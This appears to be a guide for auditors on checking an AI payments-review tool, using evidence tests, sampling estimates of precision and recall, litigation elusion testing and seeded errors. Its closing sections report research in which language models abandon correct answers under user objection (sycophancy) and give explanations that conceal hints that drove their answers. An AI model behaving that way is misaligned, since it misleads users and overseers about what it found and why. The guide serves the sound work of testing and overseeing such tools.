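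The order in the table applies only to the question of whether money came back. The bank statement would be nearly useless for checking whether the second £48,200 paid for a second delivery, because it shows how much money moved but not what it was for. A delivery note signed by the warehouse would be better evidence, even though it comes from inside the company.

Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case if they have separate origins. The haulier's statement adds evidence beyond the receipts ledger because a different company keeps it for its own purposes, while a spreadsheet exported from the ledger only repeats the ledger's entries.

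The table leaves out the tool's own summary. The Mondaq article recommends a flat rule that AI outputs support analysis but do not qualify as audit evidence. The FRC is less strict, but for the haulage finding both approaches exclude the summary. It restates the payment ledger, so it cannot be evidence about a refund that the ledger doesn't contain.

### Testing the data the tool received

Even when the company's records are correct, the tool may have worked from a faulty copy, for example because someone exported the ledger with a filter switched on. The auditor should therefore test whether the tool's data are complete, meaning they include everything they should, and accurate, meaning they match the original records.

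The simplest test is to compare counts and totals. The file given to the tool should contain 120,000 payments, and their total should match the figure for supplier payments in the general ledger. If whoever exported the file left out a euro bank account, the file might contain only 118,700 payments, but the tool's report would look just as complete. The auditor should also find out how many records the tool processed, because it may have skipped scans it couldn't read.

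Data can contain errors even when the totals match. A spreadsheet may strip leading zeros from invoice numbers, so that invoices 00731 and 731 from the same supplier end up with the same number. The amounts would still add up, but the tool could report duplicates that don't exist. To catch this, the auditor picks some payments in the file and compares every field the tool used with the original invoice.

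An auditor who starts from the file cannot find a payment that is missing from it. To find missing payments, the auditor picks payments from the bank statements and looks for each one in the file. The bank statements are a better starting point than the payment ledger because they also include payments that staff never entered in the ledger.

Whether data are complete also depends on the claim. The tool in the haulage case had all 120,000 payments, which was enough to determine what the company had paid but not what suppliers owed, because that also depends on refunds and credit notes. The auditor can catch such gaps by listing, for each type of finding, the records that could overturn it, and checking that the tool received them. Because the receipts ledger was missing, every finding of a recoverable duplicate among the 600 is in doubt, even if its citations are perfect. It would be sensible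 to add the ledger and rerun the tool before checking any more of them by hand.

### Checking that something is missing

In another invented example, the tool reports that "no approval was recorded" for a £9,600 payment for machine repairs. It can cite the payment and the rule that requires a manager's approval, but it has no record to cite for a missing approval. Whether the claim is right depends on which records the tool searched and whether an approval could be somewhere else.

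The auditor first decides what would count as an approval. It might be an entry in the purchasing system, a signed form or an email from a manager. A contract might also authorise all repairs under £10,000 in advance. For each possibility, the auditor works out where the record would be, checks whether the tool could access that location and searches it directly.

The auditor should also test the search on payments that managers are known to have approved. Suppose managers recorded approvals for 950 of 1,000 payments, and the tool's search misses 30% of those approvals. The tool would wrongly report 285 payments as unapproved, along with the 50 that really are, so about 85% of its 335 findings would be false. If the search missed only 1% of approvals, about 60 findings would remain, and roughly one in six would be false. When most payments follow the rules, a search has to be very reliable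 before its failure to find an approval is good evidence that none exists.

It is easier to show that something doesn't exist when there is a complete list that should include it. The Australian department's checkers could say that certain sections of an Act did not exist because the Act contains all its sections. For many other references, they could say only that they had been unable to find them. They found much stronger evidence than a failed search against one reference, a speech Deloitte had cited by "Justice Natalie Cujes Perry" at a legal forum in September 2014. The checkers found a Justice Perry and a separate Dr Natalie Cujes, and established that the forum had met in July and November that year but not in September.

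In the repairs case, the purchasing system might give each approval a consecutive number. If the numbers in the log have no gaps and no entry mentions the repair, the auditor can be fairly confident that nobody approved the payment in that system. A gap could mean that someone deleted an approval or that the export omitted one.

The auditor then asks the manager and the person who ordered the repair. If one of them produces an approval, the auditor checks its creation date. A form written in December for a payment made in August may truthfully describe an earlier conversation, but it doesn't show that anyone recorded an approval at the time.

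How the auditor words the result depends on the rule. If the rule requires managers to approve payments in the purchasing system before the company pays, a thorough search of that system that finds no approval before the payment date is enough to show a breach, even if the manager agreed by phone. But it doesn't prove that the manager never agreed. The auditor should therefore write "no approval in the purchasing system before the payment date" rather than "nobody approved this payment", and name any other places searched.

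## Measuring false alarms and missed problems by sampling

If a thorough check takes half an hour, checking all 600 findings in the invented payments review would take 300 hours, and checking the 119,400 payments that the tool left unflagged would take almost 60,000. Auditors avoid most of this work by checking a random sample carefully and using the results to estimate the rest. They need one sample from the flagged payments to measure false alarms and another from the unflagged payments to measure missed problems.

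### Estimating precision

The auditor numbers the 600 flagged payments, picks 100 with a random number generator and checks each one against the records. Suppose 70 turn out to be real problems. The estimated precision, which is the share of checked payments that are real problems, is 70%. At that rate, the 600 flagged payments include about 420 real problems and 180 false alarms.

Another random sample of 100 would probably give a slightly different answer. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true figure in about 95 of every 100 repeated samples. A rough margin is twice the square root of (0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100), where 0.7 is the share that are real, 0.3 is the share that aren't and 100 is the sample size. This comes to about nine percentage points either way. A slightly more accurate formula, the Wilson interval, gives 60%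 to 78%, so about 360 to 470 of the 600 are probably real.

Sampling gives a reliable estimate of precision only if the selection is random. An auditor who checks the 100 payments with the highest risk scores will probably overestimate precision, because a useful tool gives higher scores to payments that are more likely to be real problems.

An overall figure can also hide large differences between types of finding. Suppose 400 of the 600 are possible duplicates, of which 90% are real, and the other 200 are possible contract breaches, of which 30% are real. Overall precision is still 70%, but a manager who applied that figure to the contract findings would expect 140 real breaches when there are only 60. It is worth recording the type of each sampled finding, and taking a larger sample of any type that managers will make a separate decision about.

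### Estimating what the tool missed

Checking flagged payments, even all 600 of them, gives no information about recall. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove this with a simple argument in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*. Two companies could have identical flagged payments, while every unflagged payment is in order at one company and a problem at the other. An auditor who checks only flagged payments would see the same evidence at both, so no calculation from that evidence can tell them apart.

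The auditor therefore draws a random 1,500 of the 119,400 unflagged payments and checks those too. Suppose three are real problems. The *elusion rate* is the share of unflagged items that are real problems, and here the estimate is 3 ÷ 1,500, or 0.2%. Applied to all 119,400, it implies about 239 missed problems. Dividing the 420 flagged problems by the total, flagged and missed, gives the recall:

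420 ÷ (420 + 239) = about 64%

The elusion rate is the share of unflagged payments that are real problems, while recall is the share of all real problems that the tool flagged. An elusion rate of 0.2% therefore doesn't mean 99.8% recall. Because real problems are rare, 0.2% of a very large number of unflagged payments can include a large share of them.

The estimate of 239 is also very uncertain because it depends on just three payments. The rough margin used for precision doesn't work here because it would put the lower limit below zero. An exact method gives the range of elusion rates that could plausibly have produced three problems in 1,500. At the upper limit, a sample of that size would contain three or fewer problems only 2.5% of the time, and at the lower limit it would contain three or more only 2.5% of the time. For the whole pile, the limits are about 49 and 698 missed problems.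 Even if exactly 420 of the flagged payments are real problems, recall could be from about 38% to 90%.

Also allowing for the uncertainty in precision widens the range for recall only slightly, to between 34% and 91%. An auditor with time for more checks will therefore learn more about recall from unflagged items than from flagged ones.

An auditor who skipped the precision sample and assumed that all 600 flagged payments were real problems would overestimate recall, calculating it as 600 ÷ 839, or about 72%. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, warns that testing only the discarded documents can overestimate recall, and recommends sampling the reviewed ones too.

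### How litigation tests a document search

Lawyers have dealt with this problem for decades. In an American lawsuit, each side can ask the other for documents about the dispute, and the side that is asked must search its own files. Lawyers call a document that fits the request *responsive*. Searching by hand is expensive, so firms have used keywords, then machine learning, and now language models to choose which documents to hand over. The other side can't see the documents that the search didn't select.

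People are poor judges of how well a search has worked. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, describes a 1985 experiment by David Blair and M. E. Maron in which experienced lawyers searched files they knew well. The lawyers believed they were finding at least 75% of the responsive documents, but they found about 20%.

The usual remedy is an *elusion test*, in which lawyers sample the discarded documents and count the responsive ones. The test suits any method that sorts items into those to keep and those to ignore. In a 2023 dispute between the companies Deal Genius and O2COOL, a court ordered an elusion test on the documents that a set of search queries had failed to match, according to a decision on FindLaw.

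One of the most detailed protocols comes from *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), a lawsuit over alleged price-fixing of chicken. The U.S. District Court, N.D. Illinois, ordered each side to validate its search once it believed it had found nearly everything. A side that used machine review had to draw three random samples: 500 documents it had identified as responsive, 500 that a human reviewer had rejected, and 2,000 that the software had excluded before anyone read them. A lawyer who knew the case then reviewed all 3,000 in one mixed set, without being told which sample each came from or how it had been classified.

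To estimate recall, the lawyers multiply the size of each pile by the share of its sample that is responsive. They then divide the result for the first pile by the sum of all three results. The order applied the same approach to searches done entirely by people, with a sample of 2,500 documents from the rejected pile.

It is easy to forget to check the findings that human reviewers dismissed. Suppose the auditors check all 600 flagged payments, confirm 420 and dismiss 180. A second auditor rechecks a random 100 of the dismissed payments and finds that five were real problems, which implies about nine among the 180. The tool and the reviewers together then have a recall of 420 ÷ (420 + 9 + 239), or about 63%. The reviewers wrongly dismissed few real problems here, but the number could be much larger if tired staff were dismissing findings too quickly.

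Under the order, an estimated recall of 70% to 80% was consistent with an adequate review but did not prove that the review was adequate. The parties also had to consider how many documents the search had missed and whether these were new and important or repeated what it had found. The other side could judge the missed documents for itself because it received the classification of every sampled document and copies of the responsive ones that the search had missed, except those protected by legal privilege.

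The 70% to 80% range is not a good target for payments. Ten emails may prove the same fact, so missing three of them may do no harm, but each duplicate payment is a separate loss. Examining the misses suits payments much better. If all three missed payments were rounding errors of a few pounds, the manager might reasonably accept a recall of 64%. But if one was a £90,000 payment to a supplier that doesn't exist, the manager should look for others like it whatever the recall.

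Courts don't always require such figures. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, decided in June 2026, the plaintiffs wanted LinkedIn to disclose elusion estimates for a review by a language-model tool. Mondaq's *Court Declines To Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* reports that the judge refused, partly because the plaintiffs had not shown a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn had handed over. That is hard to show without an elusion estimate, which is one of the main ways to find a deficiency. A company that buys an audit service can avoid this problem by having the contract state which tests the supplier will run and which results it will share.

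The judge also allowed LinkedIn to narrow the files with 25 search strings before giving them to the tool. In *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026), a note on the case, the law firm WilmerHale expects courts to keep allowing such "pre-culling". An elusion test limited to the files that the tool received cannot detect anything the search strings removed.

### How large the sample has to be

If the auditor had found no problems in the 1,500 unflagged payments, the best estimate of missed problems would be zero, but the true number could easily be higher. If the elusion rate were 0.2%, a random sample of 1,500 would contain no problems about 5% of the time (0.998^1,500). When a sample contains no problems, statisticians use a shortcut called the *rule of three*, which divides three by the sample size to get an upper limit on the rate with 95% confidence. Three divided by 1,500 is 0.2%, so the upper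 limit is about 239 missed problems, the same number that was the best estimate before.

The auditor can also work backwards from a target recall to the sample size needed to demonstrate it. If the tool found 420 real problems, recall of 95% allows at most 22 missed ones, because 420 ÷ 442 is 95%. Twenty-two out of 119,400 is about 0.0185%, and dividing three by that rate gives a sample size of about 16,200. The table shows the same calculation for other recall targets.

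| Recall to demonstrate | Missed problems allowed | Unflagged payments to check, with no problem found |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 420 | about 850 |
| 80% | 105 | about 3,400 |
| 90% | 47 | about 7,700 |
| 95% | 22 | about 16,200 |

The rule of three overstates these numbers slightly because it treats the pile as infinite. A formula from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari that accounts for the pile's size reduces the last figure to about 14,600. They also prove that no sampling plan can do dramatically better. Suppose a plan may wrongly certify 95% recall at most 5% of the time, and must pass a tool that missed nothing at least 95% of the time. When the tool has missed nothing, the auditor still has to check about 4,700 unflagged payments on average, even if they choose each payment based on the previous results.

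A tool with recall above 95% can also fail the test. If its true recall were 96%, it would have missed about 17 or 18 problems, and a random sample of 16,200 payments would include at least one of them about 92% of the time. Finding one would mean the sample hasn't shown that recall is at least 95%, but it wouldn't show that recall is below 95%.

Each problem found raises the ceiling considerably. In an example by Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, a reviewer samples 300 items from an excluded pile of 70,000. With no misses in the sample, the upper limit for the pile is 853. One miss raises it to 1,287, and two raise it to 1,668. ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation* therefore bases the sample size on the expected elusion rate as well as on the number of items found, the size of the discarded pile and the minimum acceptable recall. (TAR stands for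 technology-assisted review, lawyers' name for document review by machine.)

Problems are rare, which makes them hard to measure even with large samples. Ahmadia and colleagues give the example of a review that samples 1,500 documents from a discarded pile of 491,500 and finds ten responsive ones. Estimated recall is 67%, with a range of 41% to 83%. They say a report should give both the estimate and the range, and explain that the range is wide because of the population, not a lack of effort. Their arithmetic is right, though three of the five authors work for Relativity, which sells review software, so they have some interest in presenting uncertain results as acceptable.

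For most reviews they recommend a single random sample from the whole population, because it gives precision, recall and the elusion rate at once. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, a manual for the company's software, recommends a similar test to users who are unsure which to choose. A single sample works well when many documents are responsive. In one worked example, a quarter of a population of one million documents is responsive, so a sample of 1,600 contains about 400 responsive documents and gives recall to within about three percentage points. In the payments review, 1,600 random payments would contain only about nine real problems. Estimating recall to within five points could take about 385 real problems, which would require a simple random sample of some 70,000 payments. Sampling the flagged and unflagged piles separately is much more efficient here.

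### Who draws the sample and who checks it

Someone other than the tool should draw the sample. A language model asked to "pick 1,500 payments at random" may not use a random number generator, and may select too many payments that are easy to read or that it has already classified as safe. Even a truly random draw covers only the records the tool loaded, so it would miss any payments that the export left out. The protocol in the chicken case expressly assumed that the lawyers had already established the collection was complete.

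It is better to have someone outside the team that runs the tool draw the sample. That person takes the full list of payments from the accounting system, reconciles it to the bank statements and marks which payments the tool flagged. They then fix the sample size and select the payments with ordinary software, recording the settings so that a colleague can reproduce the selection. Fixing the size in advance prevents anyone from sampling until the result looks good.

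The people who check the payments should not know which ones the tool flagged. A checker who knows that a payment wasn't flagged may expect it to be fine and look less carefully. The risk is greater because that expectation is usually right. With three problems in 1,500 unflagged payments, a checker could easily go through several hundred good ones before reaching a bad one. Mixing in the 100 flagged payments hides which are which and raises the proportion of real problems to about 73 in 1,600. The checker shouldn't see the tool's written reasons either, since these reveal which payments it flagged.

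Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a second pass after this blind one. The checkers review the items where they disagreed with the tool and may change their minds, and someone logs every change. This can catch real mistakes, such as an overlooked credit note, but the checkers may also defer to the tool when it is wrong. The auditor should therefore calculate recall both before and after the changes. If recall rises from 64% to 84% because the checkers decided that two of the three payments they had counted as missed problems were fine after all, someone else should look at those two payments.

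A sample also loses its value as a test once someone has used it to improve the tool. Suppose the auditor shows the three missed payments to the person who writes the tool's instructions, and that person revises the instructions until the tool flags all three. The same 1,500 payments would now give an elusion rate of zero, which would show only that the tool can find three problems it was adjusted to find. As Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari explain, those results can guide the next version of the tool, but only a new sample can test it. For the same reason, Ahmadia and colleagues pass on the advice that whoever writes the instructions should not label the test documents or see what they contain. They also suggest testing again if the instructions, the underlying model or the population changes, so a recall estimate for last year's payments may not apply after a software update.

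### When reviewers disagree

All these calculations assume that the checker can tell a real problem from a good payment. This is reasonable for a duplicate that a bank statement can confirm, but much less so for a payment that "looks risky", because two competent auditors may disagree about what that means.

*Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) shows how much this can affect a result. Cormack and Grossman reanalysed a test by the law firm Redgrave on 45,004 documents from an archive about the opioid industry. An expert judged a random 1,000 documents and found 73 responsive. Relativity's language-model tool identified 87.7% of these, with a 95% interval of 77.9% to 94.2%, while a process using Relativity's older machine-learning tool identified 64.4%.

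But the older process counted a document only if junior lawyers had also accepted it, while the language model's choices were not filtered this way. The junior lawyers had rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered responsive, so even a perfect tool could not have done much better than 64% with that filter. When Cormack and Grossman applied the filter to both tools, the older one had a recall of 64% and the language model 59.5%. Without the filter, the figures were 97.2% and 88%. They conclude that the two tools are comparable. Cormack and Grossman aren't neutral, because they developed competing methods that do well in their paper, but the unequal filter is still a flaw in the original comparison.

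Cormack and Grossman measure agreement by *overlap*, which is the number of documents that both reviewers call responsive divided by the number that at least one of them does. If one auditor marks 80 payments as problems, another marks 70, and 50 are on both lists, the overlap is 50 ÷ 100, or 0.5. The expert and the junior lawyers had an overlap of 0.322. In earlier research they cite, an expert judged the same documents at different times, and the overlap between his own judgements was between 0.602 and 0.806. Recall therefore always depends on a particular reviewer's judgement, and small differences in recall between tools may only reflect which reviewer's judgement each tool resembles.

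In the payments review, the auditor can reduce disagreement by defining each type of problem before checking starts. "Paid more than the contract price" is easier to apply consistently than "unusual pricing". Two people can then label the same few hundred payments independently. If their labels often differ, that suggests the definitions need work. A third person can settle the remaining differences, but the report should still state how many there were.

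If checkers recognise only 80% of the real problems in front of them, the sample will understate the number of problems the tool missed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari correct for this by dividing the upper limit by the share of problems that checkers can be relied on to recognise. At 80%, the upper limit of 239 after a sample with no problems would become about 299. The auditor could estimate that share by adding some known problems to the checkers' sample without telling them.

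Checkers can also mistake good payments for problems, which matters a great deal in the unflagged pile because almost everything in it is good. A checker who is wrong about one good payment in 500 would report about three problems in a sample of 1,500 unflagged payments, even if the tool had missed nothing. Every supposed miss therefore needs a careful second check before it enters the calculation.

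### Stratified sampling

An auditor often has some idea of where the missed problems are. In *stratified sampling*, the auditor uses that knowledge to divide the population into groups, called strata, and samples each one separately. Suppose 9,400 of the unflagged payments went to new suppliers or bypassed the purchasing system, and the other 110,000 were routine. The auditor checks 750 payments from each group, multiplies each group's elusion rate by its size, and adds the results to estimate the total number of missed problems.

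If 200 of the 239 missed problems were in the riskier group, this design would reduce the typical error in the estimate from about 138 payments to about 90. A simple random sample would need about 3,500 payments to be as precise. The auditor might also put the largest payments in a separate group and check every one, which removes sampling error where a single miss would cost the most.

However, the auditor still has to sample the routine group properly. Suppose a sample of 750 riskier payments contains 16 problems, which implies about 200 in the whole riskier group, and a sample of 750 routine payments contains none. By the rule of three, the problem rate among routine payments could still be as high as 0.4%, or about 440 missed problems. The auditor has learned where to look next, but can't yet claim high recall. Stratifying may even make things worse if the auditor misjudges which payments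 are risky, because the large routine group then gets too few checks.

Pooling the groups would overstate the number of missed problems. The combined sample has 16 problems in 1,500, or about 1.1%, and applying that rate to all 119,400 payments would give more than 1,200 missed problems. That estimate is far too high because the auditor deliberately took half the sample from a group that makes up only 8% of the pile.

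### Seeded errors

The auditor can test whether the tool misses problems by planting known errors, called *seeded errors*, in a test copy of the data. If the auditor plants 50 and the tool flags 40, recall on the planted errors is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 67% to 89%. This takes much less work than checking thousands of unflagged payments for rare problems, because the auditor already knows where the planted errors are.

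The result applies only to the kinds of error planted. For example, the tool might find all 25 planted duplicates that exactly copy existing payments, but only 15 of the 25 with altered invoice numbers. Its overall recall would be 80%, but its recall on the altered duplicates would be only 60%, and a different mix would change the overall figure. The test also doesn't measure how well the tool detects false invoices or payments to a manager's relatives.

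Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari reach the same conclusion about a related stress test, in which a reviewer makes altered copies of known relevant items, for example with spelling variations or scanning errors. The statistical guarantee covers only the kinds of alteration that the reviewer specified in advance. An auditor can similarly copy confirmed problems from earlier years and slightly change the supplier's name or degrade the scan. These altered cases are usually more realistic than invented errors, but they still exclude any type of problem that the company has never detected.

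The person who plants the errors should not be the one who sets up the tool, and should keep the list of errors from both that person and the tool. If a language model writes the errors, it may produce ones that a similar model can easily spot. The auditor must keep the test copy separate from the real ledger, since a planted invoice that got into the payment system could cause a financial loss.

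The 80% detection rate for seeded errors may not hold for real problems in the payments. If it did, the tool's 420 real findings would imply 525 problems in total and 105 missed, compared with the 239 missed problems estimated from the elusion sample. That sample is too small to rule out 105, but it is the only direct evidence of real problems the tool missed. Seeded errors are most useful for finding specific weaknesses. For example, if the tool misses eight of ten planted credit-note errors, the auditor knows to check credit notes separately.

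### Comparing the tool with an independent search

Another way to estimate the total number of problems is to search for them again by a different method and see how many both methods find. Biologists use the same idea to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and then see what share of the next catch is marked.

Suppose the auditor searches the same 120,000 payments by another method, such as asking suppliers for statements of account, and confirms 100 real problems, 60 of which the tool had flagged. If those 100 are typical, the tool finds about 60% of all the problems. It made 420 real findings, so the total is about 700 (420 ÷ 0.6). The two methods together found 460 different problems (420 + 100 − 60), which leaves about 240 that neither found. Even if the 420 is exact, chance alone makes the total uncertain. The 95% interval for 60 out of 100 is about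 50% to 69%, which puts the total between roughly 610 and 840.

A greater danger is that both methods may miss the same problems. Suppose another 300 improper payments went to suppliers secretly owned by employees, and neither the tool's data nor the suppliers' statements contain any sign of this. The counts would still be 420, 100 and 60, and the estimate would still be 700, but the true total would be 1,000. The estimate also comes out too low when some problems are easier for both methods to find. It can be too high if the second method mainly finds problems that the tool tends to miss, because the overlap is then unusually small.

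An independent search is therefore most informative when it uses different evidence from the tool. A second language model that reads the same ledger will probably miss more of the problems the tool missed than a check against supplier statements would.

Using several methods doesn't guarantee that nothing will be missed. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) tested ways of choosing research papers for a review of studies on gaze. Four workflows all dropped the same 209 records. A later run with the language model GPT-5.4 kept 13 of them. After rereading the titles and abstracts, the researchers judged that 11 were clearly irrelevant but two had deserved a full reading. They never established whether those two belonged in the review. They would not have known about either if they had taken the four workflows' agreement as proof that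 nothing was missing. Checking a random sample of the 209 would have tested that agreement directly.

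## Questioning the tool, and whether its answers can replace a check

Sampling shows how reliable a batch of findings is, but it takes days. Asking the tool a question takes seconds, and a good question can save a lot of checking. In the invented example of the payments review, the auditor could have exposed the false claim that a haulage firm owed the company £48,200 by first asking which files the search covered. A correct reply would have listed payments, invoices, purchase orders and contracts. Anyone who knew that the company records refunds in the receipts ledger would have noticed, before opening any records, that the ledger was missing from the list.

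Questions can also cover sets of records too large for any team to recheck by hand. An auditor might ask which of the 120,000 payments went to a bank account that the supplier had changed in the previous month. At a minute per payment, a person would need 2,000 hours to check them all. Auditors already use software in a similar way. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of companies listed in the US and is overseen by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024) reports the PCAOB's finding that auditors sometimes analyse every transaction in an account, and mainly use such analysis to identify and assess risks. An analysis of all of a company's sales might show that one customer or location is riskier than the rest.

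Other questions can bring out the tool's assumptions. Asking how it matched suppliers could show that it used names alone, and so may have treated two hauliers with similar names as one company. An auditor can also ask what would prove a finding wrong. The reply might give them something new to look for, such as a credit note or a standing contract.

In all these cases the auditor still opens a record afterwards. Skipping that step would save far more time, but it would mean treating the tool's answer as proof.

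### The rule on inquiry

Auditors use *inquiry* to mean obtaining evidence by asking people questions. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the American standard on audit evidence, describes these people as "knowledgeable persons" inside or outside the company. A note in the standard adds that "Inquiry of company personnel, by itself, does not provide sufficient audit evidence" to settle a significant claim in the accounts or to conclude that a control works. A control is a procedure meant to prevent or catch errors, such as a manager's approval of each payment.

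The FRC's *ISA (UK) 500* (2020), the British version of the international standard, is a little softer. It says that inquiry may provide important evidence, and may even reveal a misstatement, but that "inquiry alone ordinarily does not provide sufficient audit evidence" that there is no material misstatement, meaning one large enough to matter to readers of the accounts. The wording may change, because the IAASB (2026), the board that writes the international standards, is consulting on a revised ISA 500 until 15 December.

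*ISA 330* requires auditors to combine inquiry with other procedures when they test controls. *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, a 2022 statement by the SEC's chief accountant, lists "only performing inquiries" among the ways auditors have failed to respond to fraud risks.

The British wording treats bad news and good news differently, for a sensible reason. A clerk who admits to paying an invoice twice has given the auditor something to investigate, and few people confess to mistakes they didn't make. If the clerk says everything is fine, that may be true, but the clerk may also be stealing, or may have forgotten a mistake or never known about it.

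These rules are about people. The PCAOB's note refers to company personnel, and the amendments it adopted in 2024 did not specifically address artificial intelligence. Applying the rule to an AI audit tool is therefore an analogy, and its strength depends on the reasons for it.

Some of those reasons also apply to AI tools. AS 1105 treats evidence that the auditor obtains directly as more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly, so reading a bank statement is more reliable than asking a tool what the statement shows. A clerk may also know something that nobody wrote down, such as a phone call from the haulier promising a refund. Everything the tool has about these particular payments came from the files, so its answer can't add evidence to them. The clerk may also remember doing the work, whereas a language model writes each reply from the text available to it at the time. Unless the software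 saved a record of the earlier steps, an explanation the model gives on Tuesday for a finding from Monday may be a new guess.

The analogy also fails in a way that favours the tool. An auditor can ask software the same question 50 times in separate sessions, change one invoice and ask again, or ask about payments whose answers the auditor already knows. This wouldn't work with a clerk, who would remember the earlier questions and become suspicious. The auditor can therefore measure how often the tool's answers are right. If it has correctly answered one kind of question for 298 of 300 checked payments, its next answer to that kind of question deserves some weight. But that weight comes from the 300 checks against records, and it may not extend to a different kind of question, because failures tend to cluster on particular tasks.

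A tool also has no theft of its own to hide. But training can give a model other habits that make its answers unreliable.

### Answers that change under challenge

Asking a colleague "Are you sure?" can help test a conclusion, because someone with good grounds will usually stand by it, while someone who guessed may back down. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models behave this way. In its FlipFlop experiment, ten models completed seven classification tasks, and each answer was then challenged with one of five follow-up remarks that contained no new evidence. Across 67,640 of these short conversations, the models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 17 percentage points.

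Asking "Are you sure?" changed 27% of answers, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" changed 57%. Accuracy fell most on a legal task, by about 30 points.

The models changed wrong answers more readily than right ones, so a change is some evidence that the first answer was wrong. But when a model starts with far more right answers than wrong ones, changing even a small share of the right ones can lower its accuracy. GPT-4 was right about 88% of the time at first. It changed 30% of its wrong answers and only 10% of its right ones, yet its accuracy fell by about six points.

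Suppose the tool in the payments review behaved like the average model when asked "Are you sure?", and withdrew 25% of its correct findings and 36% of its false alarms. That would remove about 105 of the 420 real problems and 65 of the 180 false alarms. Precision would rise from 70% to 73%, but recall would fall from 64% to 48%. If the reviewer instead said "I don't think so, are you sure?", the tool would keep only about 193 of the 420 real problems. These rates come from models that are now very old, so the example illustrates the trade-off and doesn't predict what a current tool would do.

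*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar test of five AI assistants. After each answer, the researchers replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. In one example, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020, then apologised and changed its answer to India, citing United Nations food data. Assistants changed correct answers even when they had stated high confidence in them.

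This undermines the asymmetry in the inquiry rule. A clerk's admission is useful evidence because people rarely confess to mistakes they didn't make. If a model apologises for nearly all its correct answers, an apology is almost no evidence that an answer is wrong.

A suggestion inside the question can have a similar effect. When a user proposed a wrong answer but said they were unsure, accuracy fell by as much as 27%. A head of accounts payable could therefore remove an awkward finding without lying, by writing "I think these were two deliveries, but I'm really not sure" and accepting the reply.

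*Sycophancy* is the usual name for this tendency to side with the user at the expense of the truth. It seems to arise partly because developers train assistants on people's ratings of their replies. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared and found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred.

More recent work suggests that the problem persists. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 saved versions of open models, from five model families, at successive stages of training. Base models, which have learned to predict text but not yet to act as assistants, rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected. Every version that had gone through the later stages of training did drop answers under objection. When the objection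 named an alternative, most of these versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. If an auditor asks "Isn't this just two deliveries?" and the tool agrees, the auditor can't conclude that the original finding was weak.

Commercial audit tools may run on closed models that resist challenges better. An organisation can test this by objecting to 50 findings it has already confirmed and counting how many the tool withdraws. Using a rate from the research instead would be unwise. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that researchers measure sycophancy in five main ways and struggle to separate it from related behaviour. For example, a model may change its answer because it was unsure rather than because it was siding with the user.

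When the tool changes its answer, the reason for the change matters less to the auditor than whether the tool cites a new record. If it withdraws the haulage finding and points to a refund on 14 June, the auditor can look for the refund. If it withdraws the finding with only an apology, the evidence hasn't changed. AS 1105 requires auditors who find an inconsistency between two sources of evidence to do whatever work is needed to resolve it. Similarly, when a tool has given two answers, the auditor should save both and check the records, because the later answer isn't necessarily better.

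### Reasons that leave out the real cause

A tool may repeat its answer when questioned and still give a reason that had little to do with how it produced that answer. An explanation is *faithful* if it reports what actually produced the output. Many current models write out a *chain of thought*, which is step-by-step working in ordinary language, before they answer. If this working were always faithful, an auditor could review it much like a junior colleague's workpaper.

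Researchers test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), a larger study based on the same design, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time in Chen and colleagues' tests, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful explanations were longer than the faithful ones, so length is not evidence that an explanation is honest.

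Young tested 12 open models on 498 questions, in 41,832 runs. The share of influential hints that a model acknowledged ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The models acknowledged 53.9% of hints based on the user's opinion, compared with 35.5% of those that encouraged consistency.

A keyword search also found that the models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of cases in their working but only 28.6% in their final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models recognise a hint's influence and suppress any mention of it in the answer. The gap may instead arise because final answers are usually shorter and leave out most of the working. Either way, a reader who sees only the answer misses useful information. An organisation choosing an audit tool should ask whether the tool saves its full working and lets auditors read it.

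The exact percentages are uncertain because someone has to decide what counts as an acknowledgement. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints based on the user's opinion, two of the methods agreed hardly more often than chance.

Models can also give unfaithful reasons when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to two contradictory questions and support it with different reasoning each time. It found that models trained to reason at length generally do better but still aren't entirely faithful. An auditor can quickly test for this by asking in one session whether two £18,400 payments are for the same delivery, and in another whether they are for different deliveries. If the tool answers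 "yes" both times, at least one of its explanations justifies a wrong answer, however sensible it sounds.

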